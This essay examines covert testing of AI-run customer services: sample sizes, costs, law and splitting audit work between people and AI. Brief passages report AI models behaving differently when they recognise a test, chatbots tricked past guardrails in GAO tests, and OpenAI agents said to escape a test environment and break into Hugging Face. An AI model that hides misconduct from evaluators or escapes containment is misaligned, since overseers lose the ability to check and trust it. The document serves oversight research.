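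The findings came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart said it would immediately stop letting retailers show people different prices for the same item at the same store, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Tests of promotions and discounts could continue, which is a significant exception because the volunteers had also seen different discounts on the same product. Everyone at one Safeway paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but some saw it marked down from $5.29 and others from as much as $5.59.

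By then, senators had called for an investigation and Reuters had reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened one, so the volunteers' evidence wasn't the only pressure on the company. Still, the whole process took little more than three months, far less than EIOPA's first exercise. Anyone who doubts that Instacart has kept its promise can repeat the test with a few dozen people in an hour.

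### How testing software differs from testing staff

People have covertly tested general-purpose chatbots as well as shops and banks. Meta contractors used fake teenage accounts to test rival companies' chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026). GAO covertly tested four widely used chatbots in May 2026 and reported on the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*.

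Testers can learn some things more easily about software than about staff. A chain with 500 branches has thousands of employees, so a tester who visits one of them learns little about the rest. If the chain replaces them with a single chatbot, each test provides some evidence about the service that every customer gets. Mood and fatigue don't affect the chatbot, it is available at any hour, and many testers can use it at once.

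But language models usually generate text partly at random, so two customers who type the same thing can get different replies. Suppose a chatbot agrees to refund a fee in 60% of identical requests. Two testers who make that request will get different answers 48% of the time, even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. A single paired test would therefore prove little, as with landlords, unless testers first measured this variation by repeating the request under one name.

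The answer may also depend on the account. Instacart's documents for advertisers describe offers that vary with whether a customer is new and how close they are to a competing store. After GAO's tests, the company behind the chatbot Grok said that paid American accounts like the one GAO had used had different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). A tester with a fresh account therefore sees what a new customer sees, much as an undercover patient sees only how a doctor treats new patients. To learn how a company treats people it has years of data on, testers need help from real customers. The Instacart researchers' volunteers included some people who already used the service.

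Finally, a bank can rewrite a chatbot's instructions long before the results of an exercise as slow as EIOPA's are published, and the company that supplies the underlying model may change the model too. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, Mills (2026) counts more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, and warns that rapid changes to models make it harder for firms to test what happens to customers.

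Testers should repeat their tests regularly and whenever a company announces an update, adding new cases each time. A company that knows the questions can prepare its software for them without improving anything else. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives examples of companies that gamed standard tests.

Software can't recognise a tester's face, but it can respond to other clues, such as an account that is one day old or a customer who fills baskets and never pays. Some companies have made products that behaved better when they detected a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Some AI models have also behaved differently when they recognised a test. Human testers who use their own phones and accounts, and sometimes buy something, are harder to distinguish from ordinary customers than a program that sends a thousand questions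 in an hour.

Outside testers can't see why the software did what it did. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that these testers can only send requests and look at the replies, whereas a regulator may see logs and documents, and the company's own staff can examine the whole system. The Instacart volunteers proved that prices differed, but they had to rely on the company's own account for much of how it chose those prices.

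Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true, so more testing wouldn't have settled which of them mattered.

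### What the law allows in the European Union

European authorities have wide powers to test AI services covertly. Many of these powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which governs how officials check that products such as toys and machines meet EU rules. It lets them inspect a company's premises without notice, obtain product samples under a cover identity, and take the samples apart to find out how they work.

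The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends these powers to AI systems. It also allows authorities to use both remotely, so an official can test a chatbot without visiting an office. This part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

A power to test services is useful only if there are rules to test them against, and the AI Act contains few that apply to most customer services. Since the same date, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. A tester can check this in one visit, and the rule would have helped in some of the British webchats, where shoppers couldn't tell whether they were talking to a person. The Act's much stricter requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide whether people qualify for a loan or sift job applications. These requirements were also due to start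 in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for those two uses.

An ordinary shopping assistant or grocery-pricing program isn't usually high-risk under the AI Act. If it misleads customers, the authorities have to rely on consumer law, which already lets them make test purchases under a cover identity. So an official who wants to check whether a chatbot gives customers false information about refunds probably needs the 2017 regulation on consumer protection more than the AI Act.

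Samples are also less useful for online services. An official who buys a toy can take it apart and keep it as evidence, but one who opens an account with a chatbot gets only its replies, and the company can change the software the next day. The authorities can demand documents from the company, and sometimes the source code for high-risk systems, but the test is then no longer covert.

### False accounts in the United States

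These European powers belong to public authorities. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups have to work within the ordinary law, and in the United States they long feared that using a false account could be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids using a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has been given. Many websites require users to give accurate information, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who gave false information was breaking the law.

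Researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. They planned to post invented jobs and applicants, which the sites' terms of service did not allow. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, in March 2020, a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers' plan would not violate the Act.

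A ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but did not decide whether limits set only by a contract or policy can count. The Justice Department went further in a 2022 policy, which says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough on its own to justify federal charges. The policy is reassuring for testers, though a later administration could withdraw it.

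Even without a threat of prosecution, a company can close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. According to The Next Web, all three companies that Meta's contractors tested prohibit such work in their terms. OpenAI, for instance, forbids safety testing that it hasn't asked for. A tester who asks a bank's chatbot about overdraft fees is using it as intended, so terms like these matter less to them than to someone who wants to find out what a chatbot does when a customer behaves badly or is in danger.

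False names are also impractical for some services, even where they are legal. It is hard to open a bank account for an invented person, for example, because banks check identities to prevent fraud. Testers can use an invented name to ask a bank questions that don't require logging in, but for anything else they need volunteers with real accounts or a regulator that can arrange special ones. Volunteers who use their own names, as Instacart's customers could, avoid most of the problems with false accounts. They are still subject to the company's terms, so legislators could help by stopping companies from enforcing terms that ban honest tests by regulators and recognised consumer groups.

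## How many human checks an AI-run service would need

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees in 1% of conversations. Ten testers could ask it about fees and there would still be a 90% chance that none of them got a wrong answer. To work out how many tests a regulator needs, let *p* be the share of encounters in which the service fails, and *s* the chance that a tester notices a failure when it happens. Each test finds a failure with probability *ps*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so

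chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *ps*)

The table assumes that testers notice every failure (*s* = 1) and that a test costs $50, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Share of encounters that fail | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost at $50 a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | $2,950 |
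| 1 in 100 | 299 | $14,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $149,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1,497,800 |

A regulator can easily afford to look for common failures, but each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the cost rises about tenfold.

The Californian actors who posed as patients noticed only about 85% of the steps their doctors skipped. At that rate, finding a failure that occurs in 1% of cases would take 351 tests, instead of the 299 needed if testers caught every failure. If testers caught only 30% of a chatbot's fluent wrong answers, they would need 998 tests, so expert grading of the saved chats may be cheaper.

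The formula also works only if testers ask what real customers ask, in about the same proportions. If the chatbot always gets one question wrong and everything else right, 299 testers who ask about something else will miss the error. A regulator could collect real questions from volunteers, since the company might leave awkward ones out of its own list.

### Reading a clean result

A service that passes 300 tests in a row may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate *p* is small, the chance that *n* tests all find no failures is about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So by the rule of three, after *n* tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 tests, that limit is 1%. A chatbot that handles a million conversations a year could pass all 300 tests and still fail up to 10,000 times that year.

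The rule limits only the failures that testers would have noticed. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 2%.

One failure in 299 tests doesn't establish the failure rate either, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.01% to nearly 2%. A single failure may still be enough to act on, because an investigator can read the saved conversation, repeat the question and ask the company to explain the answer. Measuring how common a problem is takes many more tests than finding an example of it.

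Comparing two groups of customers takes even more tests. If a chatbot refuses refunds to 10% of one group and 12% of another, researchers would need about 3,800 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50 a test, that would cost roughly $380,000.

### If the service recognises the testers

Suppose the service recognises a share *r* of testers and treats those testers perfectly. Only the remaining 1 − *r* can see a failure, so the formula becomes

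chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *ps*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If a service fails 1% of ordinary customers but recognises 90% of testers and treats them properly, only one test in 1,000 would reveal a failure, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 2,995 tests. If it recognises every tester, no number of tests is enough. Recognition also makes a clean result weaker evidence. After 300 clean tests with 90% recognition, the failure rate for ordinary customers could be as high as 10%.

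This calculation assumes that the service recognises each tester separately. Software might instead pick up something that all the testers share, such as accounts opened in the same week. If there is a 90% chance that it has learned to spot the whole group, the chance of finding a failure can't rise above 10%, however many testers of the same kind the regulator sends. Ten small groups that use different accounts, devices and scripts would be much better than one large group.

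Researchers can ask a doctor afterwards whether a patient seemed fake, but they can't rely on a chatbot's answer to the same question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research on models that can often tell when someone is evaluating them. A regulator could estimate recognition by comparing the testers' chats with chats that real customers agree to share. If 30 of 1,000 customers' chats contain a failure but only 3 of 1,000 testers' chats do, and both groups asked similar questions, then

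*r* = 1 − (0.3% ÷ 3%) = 90%

Three failures are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that large would be hard to put down to chance.

### What makes software easier to test

Suppose a regulator wants to check each of a bank's 500 branches for failures that affect 1% of customers. If the branches use human staff, each one needs 299 tests, or 149,500 in total, at a cost of about $7.5 million. If they all use the same chatbot with the same instructions and data, 299 tests may be enough for all of them. A correction can also reach every branch at once.

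Many companies may use the same model, so a regulator could also pool its test results across them. Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see signs of trouble too faint to prompt it to act. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2% at 20 firms, and a regulator runs 50 tests at each. A typical firm would have one failure, too few to show that anything had changed. Across all 1,000 tests, the regulator would find about 20 failures instead of the 10 expected at the old rate. If the rate had not changed, a total that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

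Mills wants the FCA to look for such patterns by using AI to monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms. Most of that data would come from the firms, whose own AI systems may have compiled it. A few thousand covert tests a year would give the regulator its own data to compare with theirs.

### What makes it harder

Updates reduce the value of old tests. If a chatbot's owner updates it every two weeks, repeating the full 299 tests after each of the 26 updates would take 7,774 tests a year and cost about $390,000. A regulator could instead run 299 tests after one update and 59 after each of the other 25, a total of 1,774 tests for about $89,000.

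The 59 tests have a 95% chance of catching an update that makes the chatbot fail 5% of the time, but only a 45% chance of catching a new 1% failure. If the 1% failure persists through later updates, the chance of having caught it rises to about 95% by the fifth round, eight weeks after it first appeared. That delay may be acceptable for a less harmful error, such as a wrong branch address, but not for advice that leads people to miss mortgage payments.

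Outside testers often won't know when an update happens, and the bank may not know either if its supplier made the change. The testers could spread the same 1,774 tests over the year, at about 34 a week, or the regulator could require companies to report updates.

When a service treats each customer differently, a good average can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's customers are in debt, and it gives bad advice to 10% of them but treats everyone else properly. The overall failure rate is 0.2%, so testers who imitate a random mix of customers need 1,497 tests. Testers who all pose as customers in debt need 29. Targeting one group therefore greatly reduces the number of tests if the regulator already suspects where the problem is. If the problem could be in any of 50 such groups, testing each one takes 1,450 tests, almost as many as the random mix.

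Some harms are too rare for human testers to find. To find a failure that affects one conversation in a million, they would need about three million tests, which would cost $150 million at $50 each. A service with 100 million conversations a year would harm about 100 people in that time. Complaints, accident reports and court cases are more likely to reveal such failures, if nobody filters them out. Other harms appear only after the test is over. A tester who buys travel insurance from a chatbot can check the price and the documents that day, but won't learn whether the insurer unfairly rejects claims unless something goes wrong on the trip.

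Customers also never see many of the decisions that affect them. A tester can't tell that a bank's software could have offered her a cheaper loan unless another tester gets that offer. Testers can't see how a hospital's software orders the waiting list, or whether an AI-written summary for the board left out the worst complaints.

Human checkers can test the summary indirectly by submitting complaints. If testers submit 59 varied complaints and an inspector later finds every one correctly recorded, then by the rule of three, the system probably loses or distorts no more than about 5% of complaints like these. The inspector should ask for the whole register so that the company can't tell which entries came from testers. Researchers compared undercover patients with doctors' notes in the same way. The method needs both a covert tester and someone with the power to demand records.

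### Published costs

The $50 figure is lower than the published costs of most covert tests. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research in poorer countries, reports that each undercover patient visit cost $60 to $150 in an Indian project with about 8,000 visits and $900 to $1,000 in a South African project with about 400. *Unannounced standardized patients* puts the cost of an American visit at about $100 once the actors are trained and the cases written. The table also includes the New Jersey clinic visits and the FDA's tobacco checks described earlier.

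| Kind of test | Cost of each | 299 tests | 29,956 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover patients, India | $60–150 | $18,000–45,000 | $1.8–4.5 million |
| Undercover patients, US, after set-up | $100 | $30,000 | $3.0 million |
| Undercover patients, New Jersey, with feedback | $350 | $105,000 | $10.5 million |
| FDA tobacco checks | About $400 | $120,000 | $12 million |
| Undercover patients, South Africa | $900–1,000 | $270,000–300,000 | $27–30 million |

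The tobacco figure is rough. Only 63% of the inspections from 2010 to 2019 were undercover purchases, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers* (2023). The contract spending also covers several years after 2019, so dividing it by the number of inspections through 2019 would overstate the cost per inspection.

All of these tests took place in person, but online tests need no travel. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten students with a week's training posed as patients of online doctors in China and kept screenshots as a record. Phone calls can be recorded too. Rogers, Gillespie and colleagues (2014), in *Using standardized patients to train telephone counselors for a clinical trial*, recorded actors' calls to counselors who were being assessed on how well they helped smokers quit.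 So $50 seems plausible for a short chat, but too low for a mortgage application that takes several meetings.

Planning can cost more than the tests. *Cost of peer mystery shopping to increase cultural competency in community clinics* reports the cost of sending young men who have sex with men to check American clinics that test for HIV. The three research sites spent an average of $10,001 each over four months before any visits, mostly on managing the project and writing the shoppers' instructions. If chatbot testing had the same set-up cost and each conversation cost $50, each test would cost about $220 in a round of 59 and about $83 in a round of 299. The Indian project's costs also fell over time, as the teams gained experience and spread the set-up cost over more visits. A permanent testing team would therefore be better value than a new project for each company.

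### How many people it would take

If a test takes one hour of paid time, half for the conversation and half for a colleague to grade it, and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, then 299 tests would take about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. A full team of five spends nearly 200 hours in total inspecting an American nursing home, so 299 tests would take about as much work as one and a half inspections.

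A regulator that oversees 1,000 AI-run services would need about 187 people working for a year to run one round of 299 tests at each. The plan with 1,774 tests a year at each service would need about 1,100 people, two-thirds the number of federal and state workplace safety inspectors in the United States. Checking every service for failures as rare as one in 10,000, just once a year, would take almost 19,000 people.

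So human testers could check many services for common failures, but a regulator would have to reserve frequent retesting for the services that could do the most harm. The regulator would also need staff to run the programme. In a 2024 rule, CMS required states to hire independent firms to run secret shopper surveys of health plans in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The shoppers check how long patients wait for appointments and whether the plans' lists of doctors are accurate. CMS's *Medicaid Managed Care and Supporting Regulations* estimates that each state will need 110 hours of staff time in the first year, and 65 hours a year after that, to hire and manage the firm and analyse the results. The first year's hours would cost about $9,700, not counting the firm's fee. A state could apparently oversee such a contract with a small fraction of one employee's time, though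 it might then learn little about how carefully the firm worked.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents could run far more tests than people could. If an automated conversation cost ten cents, 29,956 of them would cost about $3,000. DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, reports that the Competition and Markets Authority has already built AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would, looking for illegal practices such as fees that appear only at checkout. This work helped the authority open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 more.

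The FCA tried using language models to find "sludge", design that makes it needlessly hard to do things like cancel a subscription. Staff normally look for it by clicking through websites. The models could play different kinds of customers and work through many sites quickly, but they sometimes misread pages, and their results were consistent only with carefully written instructions. The FCA concluded that people still had to check the findings.

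A person can check the failures an AI tester reports much more easily than they can check that it missed none. Suppose an agent holds 30,000 conversations and flags 100. Someone can read all 100 in a few days and repeat the worst ones by hand, after which the evidence no longer depends on the agent. But if the agent reports no failures, the regulator has to trust that it would have detected one. In the formula, its *s* could be close to zero for the mistakes the service makes, especially if both run on similar models. In that case, even 30,000 tests would provide almost no evidence that those mistakes are rare.

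Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits an AI auditor. People can partly check it by planting known mistakes. If they slip 59 wrong answers into a batch of transcripts and it flags them all, it probably misses no more than about 5% of mistakes like those. It may still miss kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, so people should also read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

AI could help choose which services to test, as machine learning could for American workplace inspections. Human choices have flaws. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that in some states the number of tobacco inspections was related to how poor a neighbourhood was, and questioned how the FDA and its contractors were choosing shops. But a program that wrongly rates a service as safe could keep testers away from it for years. A regulator with 5,000 services and 1,000 rounds of tests a year could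 let AI choose 800 and draw the other 200 by lottery. Every service would then have at least a 4% chance of being tested each year.

### When people and AI share the work

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues tested what happens when AI helps human testers. They asked 71 students at an American university to find failures in a shopping chatbot the researchers had built. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, which suggested questions, flagged possible failures and drafted a report. About half worked alone first.

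On average, a student made the chatbot fail in 4.0% of attempts without AI and 14.2% with it. Students also tried a wider range of approaches with AI, although some said its suggestions led them to write similar questions themselves. Across all attempts, 4.4% succeeded without AI and 16.5% with it. At those rates, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 67 attempts without AI and 17 with it. The students were trying to make the chatbot fail, so these rates don't measure how often it would fail ordinary shoppers.

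The students relied on the AI much more when judging and reporting. The assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. Only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful, which suggests that the assistant flagged far too much, unless the study used a stricter standard for success. One student complained that the assistant "wanted to over report". Students submitted 150 of the 160 reports drafted with AI unchanged, and one admitted spending little time thinking about them.

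Most of the students were new to this work and had only 12 minutes, so professional inspectors might be more careful. But inspectors also get tired and have quotas to meet. The assistants and the shopping chatbot both ran on models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which would not suit a regulator that wanted an independent opinion.

Four professionals who evaluate AI systems also tried the tool. They wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix, and they wanted to evaluate the AI assistants themselves.

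### What testers can learn without seeing inside

Goyal and colleagues trained small AI programs to act as auditors on three tasks. They measured how much the auditors gained from asking more questions, having more computing power, or seeing a model's internal workings.

In estimates of whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of questions and the auditor's computing power mattered more than being able to see inside the model. This is encouraging for outside testers, because the difference they want to measure appears in the model's answers.

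In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real yes-or-no answer with its answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only the reported answers spotted the swaps no better than chance, even with 1,400 questions for each model. Seeing the model's internal calculations helped considerably. The models were tiny and the cheating was simulated, but the result shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on answers that a company passes on. A tester who poses as a customer gets her answer from the live service, so the company would have to recognise her before it could swap the answer.

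The remaining task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Scores ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no access to the model's internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one layer. But even auditors with the most data and the fullest access fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Inspectors who use such a detector would therefore rely on another AI system that could fail when a service misleads people in a new way.

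Companies don't readily give outsiders this access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Nursing-home inspectors spend nearly that long in a single home, and the home doesn't choose their questions. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't question the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

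### The steps people have to keep

A regulator that wants evidence independent of AI should divide the work differently from Park and colleagues. The table compares their arrangement with one in which humans carry out a core sample of tests and AI testers could add more.

| Step | Park and colleagues | Core sample independent of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tests | AI suggests, tester decides | People write the cases and draw services by lottery |
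| Talk to the service | Tester | Tester, who saves the original conversation |
| Judge the answer | AI flags failures, tester confirms | A person decides before seeing any AI opinion |
| Write the report | AI drafts, tester edits | The tester writes the findings |
| Combine the reports | AI | People count the results |
| Decide what to do | People | People |

AI can still help with the core sample after people have recorded their verdicts. It could translate notes, search for similar cases or point out failures the graders missed, as long as the regulator keeps the originals and reports those extra failures separately. One person can tally 299 verdicts by hand in an afternoon, so the count doesn't need AI. The sample also has to include services that AI rates as safe, or the regulator can't tell whether those ratings are wrong.

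Mills recommends that AI prepare some of the FCA's supervisory actions for a person to approve, while people keep responsibility for the decisions. The students' unedited reports suggest that this approval could become a formality. The FCA could test this by occasionally putting a serious mistake into a draft and seeing whether the approver notices.
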